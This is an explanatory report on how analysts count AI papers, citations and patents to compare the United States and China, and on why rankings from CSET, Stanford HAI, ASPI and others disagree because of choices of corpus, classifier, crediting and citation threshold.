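# Counting papers and patents to measure national AI capability

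## How papers and patents are turned into a national ranking

Governments and the researchers who advise them want to know whether China is overtaking the United States in artificial intelligence. Much of their evidence comes from counting the research papers that a country's institutions publish, the citations those papers receive from later papers, and the patents that inventors seek for AI inventions. Measuring research by counting publications and citations is called bibliometrics. *Inside the AI Index* (2026), from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), ranks China first in publications, citations and patent output, and the United States first in top AI models and higher-impact patents.

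Papers and patents are attractive evidence because they are public and include identifying details. A paper gives its date, its authors and, usually, each author's institution, so an analyst can assign it to a year and a country without anyone's cooperation. The records also go back far enough to show a trend. Little else about AI has these properties, because much military and commercial work never becomes public.

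### From a count to a claim about a country

A count of papers measures national power only if three assumptions hold. First, the database must fairly represent the research a country does. Second, the amount of that research, usually weighted by citations, must reflect the strength of the country's researchers. Third, strong research must accompany or lead to the ability to build capable AI systems and put them to use. Any of these assumptions can fail while the others hold. A database can miss a country's journals, a paper can gather citations for reasons other than merit, and a country can publish a great deal of AI research but build little with it.

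Murdick, Dunham and Melot (2020) argued in *AI Definitions Affect Policymaking* that a paper's impact lies in how far it changes the direction of research, and that the number of times other AI researchers cite it approximates that impact. On this reasoning, the larger a country's share of the most-cited papers, the more of a leader it is. They called the result a "simple, imperfect approximation" of national competition.

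*ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker* (2026), published in The Strategist, the outlet of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra, acknowledges that the institute's counts measure the intensity of a country's research and not its current level in a technology, but says they point to its future level. ASPI's *Methodology* (2024) gives military and intelligence capability and manufacturing market share as examples of what might follow from a research lead. Because today's systems can't show what today's papers will lead to, a fairer test would be whether the counts from ten years ago identified the countries that are strong now. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) makes many of the same counts but doesn't go as far as inferring a country's future level from them, and treats research as one of several inputs to innovation.

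### Who does the counting

CSET is a Washington think tank that dates from 2019, according to its *Letter from the Director* (2026). It compares the United States and China using a merged corpus of scholarly literature, a corpus being the set of publication records that an analyst counts. The corpus contains more than 280 million articles, according to the *Documentation* from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), the CSET project that runs its public data tools. Licences from commercial suppliers prevent CSET from releasing the corpus, so outsiders see it through those tools. ETO's *Map of Science* sorts the literature into more than 91,000 research clusters, which are groups of papers that cite each other heavily. The Country Activity Tracker, a dashboard, compares countries on AI papers, AI patents and private investment in AI companies. CSET's figures also appear on other sites.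 For example, Our World in Data's *Artificial intelligence patent applications* (2025) republishes CSET's patent counts.

Stanford's AI Index is a yearly report on the state of the field that includes chapters on publications and patents. ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker ranks countries in 74 technologies, including several branches of AI. OECD.AI is the policy observatory of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). In February 2026, the OECD added an index that it presents as a framework for measuring national AI capabilities (OECD 2026).

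### Building the corpus

No single database holds all research, so CSET combines several. In 2023 it listed six sources, including the commercial databases Dimensions and Web of Science, the preprint server arXiv, and China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), the main database of Chinese-language scholarship. CNKI is no longer on the list, which now consists of The Lens, arXiv, Papers with Code, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. ETO explains that it and many other organisations outside China have lost access to journals that earlier versions of the corpus covered better. It asks users to take particular care with figures on Chinese authors and institutions.

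Combining sources creates duplicates, because the same work may appear as both a preprint and a conference paper, each listed in three databases. CSET's software first strips accents, punctuation and spacing from titles and abstracts. It then treats two records as the same article if they match on any two of title, abstract, reference list and DOI (the standard identifier for a publication). It does the same if they match on one of those four plus the year or the authors' surnames, or if they have nearly identical text and the same year. The software ignores titles, abstracts and DOIs that occur more than ten times when matching, because short or generic records would otherwise produce false matches. If the sources give different years for an article, it uses the earliest.

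Databases take time to add new papers and patents, so data for the most recent two years may still be materially incomplete when an analyst runs a count. A ranking for "this year" therefore usually reflects output from some time ago.

### Finding the AI papers

The next step is to decide which of these millions of articles are about AI. CSET uses a classifier, a program that labels each paper as AI or not AI, based on what researchers themselves consider AI. An analyst could instead search for terms such as "neural network", but would have to keep updating the list because the vocabulary changes quickly.

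CSET's definition of AI comes from subject tags on arXiv, where scientists post papers before or alongside formal publication. Authors tag each paper with one or more subjects, and volunteer editors in the field check and correct the tags. *Identifying AI Research* (Schoeberl, Toney and Dunham, 2023) counts six of the subjects as AI: artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision, computation and language, robotics, and multiagent systems. The team used papers with any of these tags as positive examples and all the rest as negative ones. They then trained SPECTER, a language model designed for scientific documents, to predict the label from a paper's text. The trained model can label papers that never appeared on arXiv and have no tags. Its definition of AI is implicit, and CSET can update it by retraining the model on newer tags as the field changes.

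Precision is the share of items labelled AI that really are AI, and recall is the share of real AI items that the classifier finds. Schoeberl and colleagues measured 89 percent precision and 87 percent recall on 234,353 arXiv papers held back from training, of which 37,136 had AI tags. The classifier found about 32,300 of the AI papers, missed about 4,800, and wrongly labelled about 4,000 other papers as AI. The two kinds of error nearly cancel in the total, but they could still distort a comparison of countries if the missed papers came disproportionately from one of them.

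Those scores also hold only for arXiv. Nobody can calculate precision or recall for the full corpus, because it has no expert labels. As a partial check, Schoeberl and colleagues ran the classifier on papers from 13 leading AI conferences, and it identified 81 percent of them as AI. Many of these papers were also in the training data, which made the test easier. However, leading conferences also accept work that is only loosely AI, and the test counted such papers as misses when the classifier rejected them. One was a measurement study of an anonymous online marketplace.

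Language is a harder limit because the classifier works only on English text. The 2023 brief recommended searching Chinese text with Chinese keywords, of which CSET had 35, but the team had not directly tested how accurate that search was on Chinese publications. In the current corpus, the AI models run only on articles from 2010 onwards that have an English title or abstract.

### Giving papers to countries

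All the producers then assign each AI paper to a country by its authors' institutions, regardless of nationality. ETO's *Country AI Activity Metrics* gives the example of a professor who moves from the University of Texas to the University of Tokyo. Her Texas papers still count for the United States, and her later ones count for Japan. A Chinese citizen working in a California laboratory likewise adds to the American total. The count shows where people did the work, which may be quite different from where a country's talent comes from or where it will go next.

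Many papers are not counted for any country because the database does not record an institution for them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) could not assign 39.3 percent of 2024 AI publications to a country, more than twice China's share. The report attributes a sharp rise in the unassigned share to changes in the data rather than to anything researchers did.

Producers of rankings differ in how they credit papers with authors in several countries. Suppose a paper has five authors, of whom three work at US institutions, one works at a Chinese institution, and one is affiliated with institutions in both countries.

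Under full counting, every country with an author on a paper receives one whole credit, so a paper with American and Chinese authors gives one credit to the United States and one to China. The countries' credits therefore add up to more than the number of papers. CSET currently uses full counting, on the grounds that an outsider cannot observe how much each author contributed.

Fractional counting divides one credit per paper among its authors. If a paper has three authors in the United States, one in China and one with an affiliation in each country, ASPI gives each author 0.2 and splits the fifth author's share equally between the two countries. The United States receives 3 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.7 and China receives 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. ASPI argues that full counting favours papers with long author lists, and that fractional credit better predicts which individuals will win Nobel Prizes or fellowships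 of prestigious societies. That evidence about individual scientists does not establish that fractional counting is the better measure for countries.

The 2020 brief by Murdick and colleagues, which compared China, the United States and the European Union, used a third rule. It left out any paper with authors in more than one of the three, so that their shares wouldn't overlap. Under this rule, the example gives 0 and 0. The brief reported that only four percent of AI papers had affiliations in several countries, but CSET later found that joint US-China work made up 28 percent of the United States' highly cited AI papers in 2021. The rule can therefore exclude a small share of all papers but a much larger share of the highly cited ones.

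### Ranking by citations

Most rankings also consider citations, because a simple count gives a widely used method and a paper that nobody reads equal weight. Raw citation totals are also misleading, because a paper from 2015 has had years longer to collect citations than one from 2022, and some fields cite more heavily than others. Analysts therefore use a citation percentile, which ranks a paper by its citations among papers from the same year and field. A paper at the 90th percentile has more citations than about 90 percent of that group. Papers above a set threshold, commonly the top 10, 5 or 1 percent, are called highly cited, and only these papers count toward the national totals under this measure.

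A paper's citation percentile depends on which papers it is compared with. CSET has calculated percentiles within subject fields, but the documentation of its corpus describes a comparison with all articles from the same year. ASPI ranks papers within the set its own searches found for the technologies it tracks. Very many papers have identical citation counts, so a ranking also needs a rule for ties. Murdick and colleagues included every paper tied at the cut-off instead of choosing among them arbitrarily.

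In the last step, the analyst adds up each country's credits above the cutoff for each year and usually divides by the world total, because scientific publishing doubles in volume roughly every 15 years and nearly every country's raw numbers rise with it. China is said to overtake the United States in the year its share passes the American one, which was 2018 in the 2020 brief's count of the top 1 percent of AI papers.

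The main producers combine these choices as follows.

| Producer | Source of records | How it finds AI papers | Credit for shared papers | Use of citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | Merged corpus | Classifier trained on arXiv tags | Full | Percentiles, often the top 10 percent |
| Stanford HAI | OpenAlex | Program that matches titles and abstracts to some 15,000 computer science topics | Full | Share of all citations; the 100 most-cited papers |
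| ASPI | Web of Science | Keyword searches | Fractional | Top 10 percent |
| OECD | OpenAlex | OpenAlex's own tags for AI and machine learning | Full and fractional | Citations per year since publication |

### Patents

CSET describes a patent as an exchange in which an inventor discloses an invention to the public and receives protected rights over it. In *Patents and Artificial Intelligence*, Thomas and Murdick (2020) recommend counting patents because the records can show which countries are especially active in AI and which organisations are behind the key inventions. The method is similar to the one for papers, but it uses keywords and patent offices' classification codes instead of the arXiv classifier. A patent's link to a country is looser than a paper's, because CSET credits an invention to the country or regional office where the inventor first applied. An invention that a Korean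 company files first in the United States therefore counts as American.

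## Why counts of papers and citations disagree

Careful analysts who follow the same steps can still disagree about which country leads in AI research and when the lead changed, because each step allows several defensible choices that affect the United States and China unequally.

### Deciding what counts as AI

In 2020 Murdick and colleagues used three methods to find AI papers in the same set of English-language articles from 2010 to 2019. An early version of CSET's arXiv-trained classifier labelled 1.73 million of them as AI. A search for more than a hundred keywords and patterns found 1.08 million. A method from the publisher Elsevier, which used machine learning to weight keywords, found 1.42 million. Together the methods identified about 2.7 million articles, but only 504,000 of these, or 18.8 percent, appeared in all three sets. The overlap rose to only 32 percent among the most-cited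 1 percent of articles.

Schoeberl and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2023 with four methods and a larger corpus that included Chinese-language records. At least one method labelled five million papers as AI, and all four agreed on about 595,000. The American share of AI papers was 13 or 14 percent with every method. China's share ranged from 35 percent, when the team selected whole clusters of papers that cite each other, to 44 percent, when it used keywords.

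Language explains part of that range. The keyword list included Chinese terms, and 26 percent of the papers it found had a Chinese title or abstract, compared with 16 percent of those in the clusters. But the keyword search, which gave China its largest share, was a poor guide to the research that AI specialists select as important. It found only half of the papers from leading AI conferences, while the classifier found 81 percent.

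### The year China overtook the United States

Murdick and colleagues found that China passed the United States in the top 1 percent of AI papers in 2018. The Allen Institute for AI, an American research institute, had projected this for 2025. One difference is that the institute made a forecast, while Murdick and colleagues counted existing papers.

Murdick and colleagues suggested several further reasons. The institute took its AI papers from a subject label in Microsoft Academic Graph, a large bibliographic database, and only 29 percent of the papers overlapped with CSET's. It assigned articles to countries partly by their language and by institutions' names and websites, which gave a different result from CSET's for 10 percent of articles. It also used citation counts from one database and did not say how it handled ties, whereas CSET took the highest count from three databases and included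 every tied paper. CSET did not measure how many of the seven years each choice accounts for.

The choice of database alone could move the date by one to three years. Databases hold different articles and record different citation counts for the same article. Web of Science recorded fewer citations than Microsoft Academic Graph for 75 percent of the AI articles that appeared in both.

A single date for AI also hides large differences between its branches. In the top 1 percent, China passed the United States in computer vision in 2017 and in robotics in 2019. In natural language processing, the branch that produced today's chatbots, it had not done so by 2019, when the data end. An analyst whose definition of AI includes more vision papers will therefore tend to find an earlier crossing than one whose definition includes more language papers, even if both count correctly.

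### Chinese-language research and the loss of CNKI

An English-language database can miss much of what Chinese researchers publish. In *A Quantitative History of A.I. Research in the United States and China*, Ish, Lohn and Curriden (2019) searched Scopus for "machine learning" and found 4,365 articles from Chinese institutions. The equivalent Chinese term returned 10,733 results on CNKI, a Chinese database, about two and a half times as many. This comparison uses only one search term, so it is weak evidence for the size of the whole literature.

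CSET added CNKI to its corpus for this reason. In *Counting AI Research*, it compared publication trends with and without CNKI and warned that its totals could differ from those of analysts who lacked it. The addition changed the corpus substantially. Schoeberl and colleagues found that 21 percent of publications since 2010 with at least one citation link to another had a Chinese title or abstract.

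CSET then lost this source. Times Higher Education's *China block on foreign access to journal portal ‘damages knowledge’* (2023) reports that CNKI holds more than 90 percent of the scholarly publications that appear in China. From 1 April 2023 CNKI cut off foreign universities from some of its resources, apparently on the orders of the security services. CSET had received notice in March of changes to its own access. The Wall Street Journal reported that American think-tank studies drawing on open Chinese sources had helped prompt the restrictions, and named CSET among the think tanks, so CSET's use of the database may have contributed to its loss of access. Some subscribers later regained access. CDL's *Access Restored to CNKI Resources* records that the University of California's suspended databases began to return in mid-March 2024.

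CSET's documentation does not show exactly when CNKI left the corpus. CSET listed it as a source in May 2022 and still did in July 2023. ETO's change log records new data sources on 22 November 2023 and another source update on 16 October 2025, but neither entry names CNKI. The 2023 update is the more likely date because it was the first after the restrictions began. The public descriptions changed later. Our World in Data's *Scholarly publications in artificial intelligence* (2025), which republishes CSET's counts, still carried the label "English- and Chinese-language". Our World in Data's *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2026) states in its notes that the classifier reads only English titles and abstracts and that many Chinese journals are missing from the sources.

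The missing journals probably matter more than the classifier's inability to read Chinese. In the 2023 comparison, the keyword search could find papers with no English text, but 96 percent of the papers it found had an English title or abstract, so reading only English would have lost about 4 percent of them. Losing a database removes every paper that appeared only there, including those with English abstracts. In the current corpus, no language except English accounts for more than 5 percent of titles. Someone comparing a CSET chart from 2022 with one from 2026 could mistake the loss of journals for a fall in Chinese research.

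### Papers without a country

Stanford HAI could not assign 39.3 percent of 2024 AI papers to a country, which affects every other share. In its count of English-language publications, China has 17.8 percent and the United States has 7.3 percent. Leaving out the unassigned papers raises China's share to about 29 percent and the American share to about 12 percent. This makes China's share of the world's AI research look much larger, although its lead over the United States stays at 2.4 to 1.

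Leaving out the unassigned papers assumes that they divide among countries as the rest do. If they don't, the true shares could differ noticeably from both pairs of figures. The United States would be ahead only if its share of the unassigned papers exceeded China's by more than 25 percentage points, which would require a strong bias in the missing records.

Missing records can also create false trends. The American share of publications fell by three percentage points in 2024, while the American share of citations fell only from 13.0 to 12.6 percent. A jump in papers not assigned to a country lowers the share of every named country, so some of the apparent decline may not reflect a change in American research.

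*Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (Hung, 2025) also uses OpenAlex, the database behind Stanford's figures. It uses the OECD's definition of AI and fractional counting, and its shares cover only the roughly 51 percent of papers with a known institution. By this count, China had 33 percent of AI papers in 2024 and 36 percent in 2025, when the United States had 12 percent.

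### How far up the ranking to look

A country's number of highly cited papers is its total output multiplied by the share that passes the citation threshold. A country can therefore lead because it publishes more or because a larger share of its papers are highly cited. ITIF's *China Now Leads World in Number of Top Cited Scientific Research Papers* (2022) gives figures for all the sciences around 2019. China published 407,181 papers, of which 1.2 percent were in the world's top 1 percent by citations, and the United States published 293,434, of which 1.5 percent were. That comes to roughly 4,900 top papers for China and 4,400 for the United States, so China led because it published more.

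AI research shows a similar pattern. In Stanford HAI's figures for 2024, China received 20.6 percent of all citations to AI papers and the United States 12.6 percent, but the average American paper received about one and a half times as many citations as the average Chinese one. When only papers above a citation threshold are counted, a low threshold favors the country with more papers, while a higher one gives more weight to the American advantage in citations per paper. Murdick and colleagues tried several thresholds and found that China's share was generally larger at lower ones.

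CSET's comparisons used different citation thresholds. Its 2021 study counted the most-cited 5 percent of papers and found that Chinese researchers' output rose from half the American total in 2010 to parity in 2019. A later update counted the top 10 percent and found that China's share passed the American share in 2016. Hung, who counts roughly the top quarter by citations per year as "high-impact", also finds that China has recently held the largest share. Stanford HAI counts only the 100 most-cited papers of each year, or about one paper in 2,600 for 2024. The United States had authors on 64 of these in 2021 and 46 in 2024, while China's count rose from 33 to 41.

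| Papers counted | Producer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly the top 25 percent | Hung | China ahead in recent years |
| Top 10 percent | CSET | China ahead from 2016 |
| Top 5 percent | CSET | Level in 2019 |
| Top 1 percent | Murdick and colleagues | China ahead from 2018 |
| 100 most cited | Stanford HAI | United States ahead each year from 2021 to 2024 |

The order is not perfect, since China took the lead in the top 1 percent a year before it drew level in the top 5 percent. One reason may be that the 2020 brief left out papers with coauthors from more than one of China, the United States and the European Union. Leaving out US-Chinese papers doesn't change the gap between the two countries, because both lose the same number. But leaving out US-European papers lowers only the American count, and the United States has closer ties than China to other leading producers of AI research.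 The rule would therefore tend to make China appear to overtake the United States earlier.

Papers written jointly by American and Chinese researchers make up a large part of both countries' totals. In 2019, they were 24 percent of each country's AI papers in the top 5 percent by citations. In 2021, they were 28 percent of American papers in the top 10 percent, but about 17 percent of Chinese ones. Since the joint papers are the same in both totals, China had about 1.6 times as many papers in the top 10 percent as the United States that year. CSET found that much of China's gain on the United States came from papers with no foreign co-author, so collaboration with Americans does not explain that part of the gain.

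Counts of the 100 most-cited papers should be read with more caution than the broader measures, because with only 100 papers, a few can change how countries compare. China's count rose by eight between 2021 and 2024, and seven of those papers came in the last year, when the count went from 34 to 41. The 2024 papers have also had the least time to collect citations, so the list may still change.

### Who is doing the citing

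Citation counts are affected by home bias, the tendency of researchers to cite work from their own country. This can happen innocently, because researchers read papers in their own language and know the work of colleagues nearby. It could also be a response to official incentives. ITIF raised this possibility for China, where the Communist Party actively funds and rewards research, but said its extent was unclear.

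Home bias makes average citations per paper misleading only when one country's authors favour their compatriots' work more than the other's do. It does not automatically favour the country with more papers. Suppose country A publishes 300 papers and country B publishes 100, all equally good and each citing ten others. If authors in both countries cite only their compatriots, the average paper in each country receives ten citations. If only A's authors do this, while B's spread their citations evenly over all 400 papers, A's papers average 12.5 citations and B's average 2.5.

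The number of papers a country publishes matters more at the top of the citation ranking. A paper can receive at most one citation from each other paper, so the maximum is 99 in a group of 100 papers that cite only each other, and 299 in a group of 300. If researchers in two countries favor domestic papers equally, that preference can therefore still lift more of the larger country's papers over a high citation threshold.

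CSET found that highly cited Chinese AI papers received 35 percent of their citations from outside China. About 38 percent of the AI papers that the classifier found in CSET's 2023 corpus had authors at Chinese institutions, so if researchers ignored nationality, some 60 percent of the citations should have come from abroad. The comparison is rough because the 35 and 38 percent figures cover different years and papers, but the gap is wide enough to suggest a real home bias. It does not show that Chinese authors are more biased than American ones, and only such a difference would distort the averages. CSET found that American papers receive more international citations than Chinese ones and attributed this to the United States' closer ties with other leading AI producers. It also found that foreign citations to top Chinese papers had risen steadily, so domestic citations cannot account for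 all of China's progress.

Acceptance at selective conferences gives a partial check on citation counts, because reviewers choose the papers before anyone has had much chance to cite them. At 13 top AI conferences, China's share of papers rose from 13 percent in 2010 to 31 percent in 2019, while the American share fell from 55 to 51 percent. China was still well behind at these conferences in the year it drew level with the United States in the top 5 percent of papers by citations. Conference counts are also biased, because researchers differ in where they prefer to publish, but both measures show China gaining quickly.

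In Stanford HAI's figures, which use OpenAlex data, China's share of citations (20.6 percent) exceeds its share of papers (17.8 percent), but by much less than in the United States and Europe. One would expect a country that publishes many weak papers to have a smaller share of citations than of papers. However, papers with no known country probably attract few citations, which would make almost every named country look better than average. Hung treats citations as a sign of influence, not quality, because language, the size of a field and a paper's existing fame all affect them.

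### CSET and ASPI on the same question

The most direct disagreement is between ASPI and CSET, which both examined the top 10 percent of papers by citations from 2018 to 2022. ASPI found that China had more of these papers than the United States in machine learning, and that the two had comparable shares in natural language processing. CSET found the United States ahead in both fields, although China led in its count for AI as a whole.

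CSET identified four differences in method: where each producer got its records, how it found relevant papers, how it credited shared papers, and the group within which it ranked papers by citations. For these two subfields, CSET found papers by sorting its corpus into fields of study rather than with the classifier it uses for AI as a whole.

Because all four differ at once, we cannot tell from the comparison which of them reversed the result. The source of records is one plausible cause. Web of Science, which ASPI used, held only 48 percent of the AI articles that CSET's classifier found across three databases in 2020. CSET's corpus also includes arXiv preprints, which private AI laboratories such as OpenAI often use to report their latest work, and leaving these out would probably hurt the United States more than China. CSET's full counting may also help the United States, because it gives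 a country full credit for every paper written with a foreign partner.

ASPI's newer figures show China further ahead. According to The Strategist, China published the most high-impact papers in 69 of 74 technologies between 2021 and 2025, up from 66 between 2020 and 2024. The United States had narrowly led in the three technologies China gained, which include natural language processing. In machine learning, China now meets ASPI's test for a high risk of monopoly, which means that it publishes more than three times as much high-impact research as its nearest competitor and has at least eight of the top ten institutions. Differences in counting rules that can easily reverse a narrow lead are much less likely to reverse a threefold one.

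## What patent counts show and what distorts them

China's lead is much larger in patents than in papers. Stanford HAI counts 131,121 AI patents granted worldwide in 2024 and credits 74.2 percent to China and 12.1 percent to the United States, a ratio of about six to one, compared with 2.4 to one for publications. In 2015, the American share was 42.8 percent. The gap is smaller relative to population, with 7.0 grants per 100,000 people in China and 4.7 in the United States. South Korea leads both with 14.3. But a patent is a legal right in one place, and one invention can produce several patents, or none if its owner prefers secrecy, so the size of China's lead depends heavily on what an analyst counts.

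### From one invention to several patents

Suppose a company in Beijing invents a way to recognise speech in noisy rooms. It applies for a patent in China in March 2021 and in the United States that June. As Thomas and Murdick explain, most patent offices keep an application confidential for 18 months and then publish it, even if nobody has examined it yet. By the end of 2022, the records contain two published applications for this one invention.

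An examiner then decides whether the invention is new, useful and not obvious to someone skilled in the field, often after long negotiation with the applicant. The US office examines every application unless the applicant withdraws it, and in 2020 this took just under two years on average. In China the applicant has three years to request an examination, so a grant can come more than four years after filing. If the US office grants the patent in 2023 and the Chinese office grants it in 2025, there are then four documents, but they form one patent family, the set of all applications and grants for the same invention.

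These sources would count this invention differently. CSET's figures in Our World in Data's *Annual patent applications related to artificial intelligence* (2026) would show one application for China, where the company first applied. Stanford HAI also counts each family once, but it would credit the United States, whose office granted the first patent. *AI Patents in the United States and China* (Fang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) counts every grant at each office, so it would record one grant for each country.

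Counting patent documents instead of families can nearly double a total. CSET's 2020 database held 287,532 AI patent documents but only 155,770 families. Four-fifths of the documents were published applications, many too recent for an examiner to have ruled on them.

### Patent offices and the countries behind them

A US or Chinese patent protects an invention only in the country that granted it, so companies apply wherever they expect to make or sell something. In 2019, about half of the applications to the US patent office came from abroad, while Chinese applicants filed almost 90 percent of those to the Chinese office. The US total therefore includes much more foreign invention than the Chinese total.

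An analyst who wants to know where inventions come from can use the inventors' addresses instead. NCSES, the US government's statistics centre for science, does this in *International priority patent families granted, by technology and selected country or economy* (2026) and counts 954 international AI patents for India in 2024. Stanford HAI counts only about 530 AI patents of any kind for India. The two define AI differently, but one likely reason for the gap is that foreign offices are often the first to grant patents on Indian inventors' work.

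A patent's country of origin can be unclear. Alibaba has filed some of its patents through a company in the Cayman Islands, and analysts disagree about which country should get the credit when IBM patents work from its Chinese laboratory. Thomas and Murdick tested CSET's rule, which treats the country of first filing as the origin, on 7,335 machine learning patent applications. The country of first filing matched the applicant's country in 85 percent of cases and the first inventor's in 81 percent.

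### What the law lets inventors patent

US law keeps some AI inventions out of patent records. Mathematical relationships and algorithms count as abstract ideas, which nobody can patent. After a 1998 court ruling, inventors could patent many such ideas if they ran on a computer, and applications surged. In the 2014 Alice case, the Supreme Court ruled that running an abstract idea on an ordinary computer was not enough. An applicant must now show either that the invention puts the algorithm to practical use, for example by making a machine work better or helping to treat a disease, or that it adds something substantial to the algorithm.

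This requirement tilts American counts towards applications of AI. Stanford HAI describes one US patent on a system that forecasts the path and severity of hazards and maps the infrastructure at risk. A better general method for training models could matter far more but be much harder to patent. Court rulings can also change the number of patents even when the amount of invention stays the same.

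Utility models, which critics of China's patent counts often point to, have little effect on counts of AI patents. A utility model is a lesser kind of patent that lasts 10 years instead of 20 and goes through a lighter examination. The Chinese office received almost two million applications for them in 2019, compared with 1.4 million for invention patents. But a utility model can only protect something with a physical shape and structure, which excludes software and methods. Utility models made up only about 3 percent of Chinese AI patents in CSET's 2020 data, and Fang and colleagues leave them out.

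### Why the totals differ so much

Fang and colleagues count 183,302 AI patents granted in China in 2023 and 48,197 in the United States. Stanford HAI's figures for 2024 are about 98,000 and 15,900. (Its text gives 15,290 for the United States, but its chart and the 12.1 percent share both fit the higher number.)

The difference in years doesn't explain the gap between the counts. Stanford HAI's world total grew by 8.2 percent in 2024, so it must have been about 121,000 in 2023, well below Fang and colleagues' count for China alone.

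Counting patent families instead of grants explains part of the gap, mainly in the US figures. When a foreign company already holds a patent at home, Stanford HAI doesn't count its later US patent on the same invention. Few applications to the Chinese office come from abroad, so removing duplicates is unlikely to halve the Chinese total.

Most of the gap for China must therefore come from differences between the classifiers. Fang and colleagues' classifier labels about a fifth of all patents in each country as AI. It covers seven technologies, including AI hardware and planning, and planning alone accounts for about 14 percent of all patents. Stanford HAI searches titles and abstracts for AI terms, adds patents with relevant classification codes, and manually checks the results to reduce false matches.

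The American figure from Fang and colleagues may also be too low. They count 227,499 US patents of all kinds in 2023, but the US office received 621,000 applications in 2019 and has tended to grant just over half, which would mean more than 300,000 patents a year.

Neither of these counts shows where inventions originate. *Owning the Intelligence* (2025) matches an earlier edition of Stanford's patent data to company records and credits each patent to the applicant's country.

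| Count | Years | China | United States | Who gets the credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI | 2024 | about 98,000 | about 15,900 | First office to grant |
| Fang and colleagues | 2023 | 183,302 | 48,197 | Every office that grants |
| Fang and colleagues | 2010–2023 | 651,629 | 659,504 | Every office that grants |
| *Owning the Intelligence* | 2010–2023 | 220,463 | 80,371 | Applicant's country |

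Over the 14 years to 2023, China and the United States are level in one count, and China leads by 2.7 to one in the other. The counts define AI differently, so the method of crediting patents to countries isn't the only cause of the discrepancy. But counting by applicant should favour China, because it removes the many foreign inventions from the American total.

### How well the classifiers work

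Neither patent office has an official category for AI, so researchers have to train and test their classifiers on patents labelled by hand. The US patent office published such a dataset, along with a classifier for eight AI technologies. Fang and colleagues argue that the classifier is unreliable, with a precision of 40.5 percent and a recall of 37.5 percent. At those rates, if it flags 1,000 patents as AI, 405 are correct. Those 405 are 37.5 percent of the 1,080 real AI patents, so the classifier misses the other 675. The total of 1,000 is close to the true number, even though most of the flagged patents are not AI patents. A national count could therefore look accurate while a list of leading companies from the same data was badly wrong.

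Fang and colleagues report 97.0 percent precision and 91.3 percent recall for their classifier, but the patent office's scores come from a different test. The office had examiners review patents by hand, while Fang and colleagues used documents held back from the office's training collection, which consists of chosen examples of AI and non-AI patents. Ordinary patents probably include more borderline cases, so the 97 percent likely overstates the classifier's precision on them. The office's low scores could also come from a small sample. They are exactly the percentages that would result if its classifier flagged 37 patents, 15 of them correctly, in a sample with 40 actual AI patents.

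The criticism also applies to a version that the patent office has replaced. *The artificial intelligence patent dataset (AIPD) 2023 update* (Pairolero, Toole and colleagues, 2025) describes a new version built on a language model for patents and compares it with the old one on documents where the two disagreed. The new version had 68 percent precision and 79 percent recall, compared with 50 and 21 percent for the old one. This is good evidence of improvement, although as few as 30 documents could give these percentages. It doesn't show how well the new version performs overall, because the test leaves out every patent that both versions classified the same way.

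Fang and colleagues have better evidence for their classifier than its headline scores. They compared other patents with the set that both their classifier and the patent office's label as AI. Patents that only their classifier accepts have much stronger citation links to this set than patents that only the office's accepts, and in most subfields they also share more of its vocabulary. Chinese patents passed similar tests, but these tests are indirect and don't measure precision or recall for China. *Data and methods for identifying artificial intelligence-related patents* also reports serious weaknesses in widely used classifiers, and better results from its own. Someone would need to run all of these classifiers on the same random sample of American and Chinese patents to establish which totals are most accurate.

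### The quality of Chinese patents

Critics argue that subsidies and tax breaks led Chinese companies to file large numbers of weak applications. In 2017 only 26 percent of applications by Chinese residents succeeded at the Chinese office, compared with 68 percent of those by foreigners. In 2016 Chinese applicants filed only 4 percent of their applications abroad, while American applicants filed over 40 percent abroad. A company that files only at home may doubt that its invention would survive examination elsewhere, or it may have no foreign customers.

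Thomas and Murdick set out these criticisms in 2020 but saw signs of improvement. In 2019 China's patent office granted 45 percent of the invention patents it examined, close to the American rate, although that figure excludes applications whose owners never requested an examination. China also became the largest user of the Patent Cooperation Treaty that year. The treaty lets an inventor file one international application and choose countries later, and China's applications under it rose from 26,000 in 2014 to 59,000 in 2019. In AI, however, the United States was still far ahead. CSET found 13,487 AI applications under the treaty that began as American filings and 2,894 that began as Chinese ones.

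In January 2021, China's patent office told local governments to stop subsidising patent applications by that June and to phase out payments for granted patents by 2025. The number of patents granted still rose. Fang and colleagues count 895,488 Chinese invention patents granted in 2023, about twice the 453,000 of 2019. This increase doesn't show that a larger share of applications succeeded, because the office may have examined more of them. Foreign filing has grown more slowly than before, with about 70,000 Chinese applications under the Patent Cooperation Treaty in 2024.

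Thomas and Murdick expected the next few years to show whether the surge in Chinese AI patent applications would lead to granted patents. Many of the applications evidently did. CSET's database held 56,677 AI patents granted worldwide in the two decades to March 2020, while Stanford HAI credits China with about 98,000 in 2024 alone. Even allowing for different definitions, it is no longer plausible to dismiss China's AI patents as merely unexamined applications. These counts don't show whether the inventions are important.

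### Which patents later inventors cite

Analysts often use forward citations, the citations a patent receives from later patents, as a sign of influence. American patents received 51.9 percent of all forward citations to AI patents granted from 2010 to 2024, and Chinese patents received 29.8 percent. Stanford HAI also estimates that 19 percent of American AI patents remain uncited ten years after publication, compared with 44 percent of Chinese ones.

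Chinese patents are newer on average, which lowers their citation total. This affects the uncited shares less. For each month after publication, Stanford HAI calculates how many of the patents still uncited at that age receive their first citation, so a patent from 2023 affects only the months it has existed. But the estimates for later months come only from older Chinese patents, so they cannot show whether recent ones are better.

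Inventors, like researchers, mostly cite work from their own country. *Owning the Intelligence* gives the number of citations in each direction from 2010 to 2023.

| Citing patents | Citations to US patents | Citations to Chinese patents |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 759,316 | 26,331 |
| China | 137,950 | 590,617 |
| Japan, European Union and South Korea | 144,751 | 17,221 |

Counting domestic citations helps China more than the United States. American patents lead in citations by 1.6 to one when domestic citations are included and by 6.5 to one when they are excluded. Inventors in Japan, the European Union and South Korea cite American patents about eight times as often as Chinese ones. Some of this gap may reflect language and age, since Chinese patents with no foreign equivalent are harder for outsiders to find and many Chinese patents are recent. The gap is still the strongest evidence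 that American AI patents have had more influence abroad.

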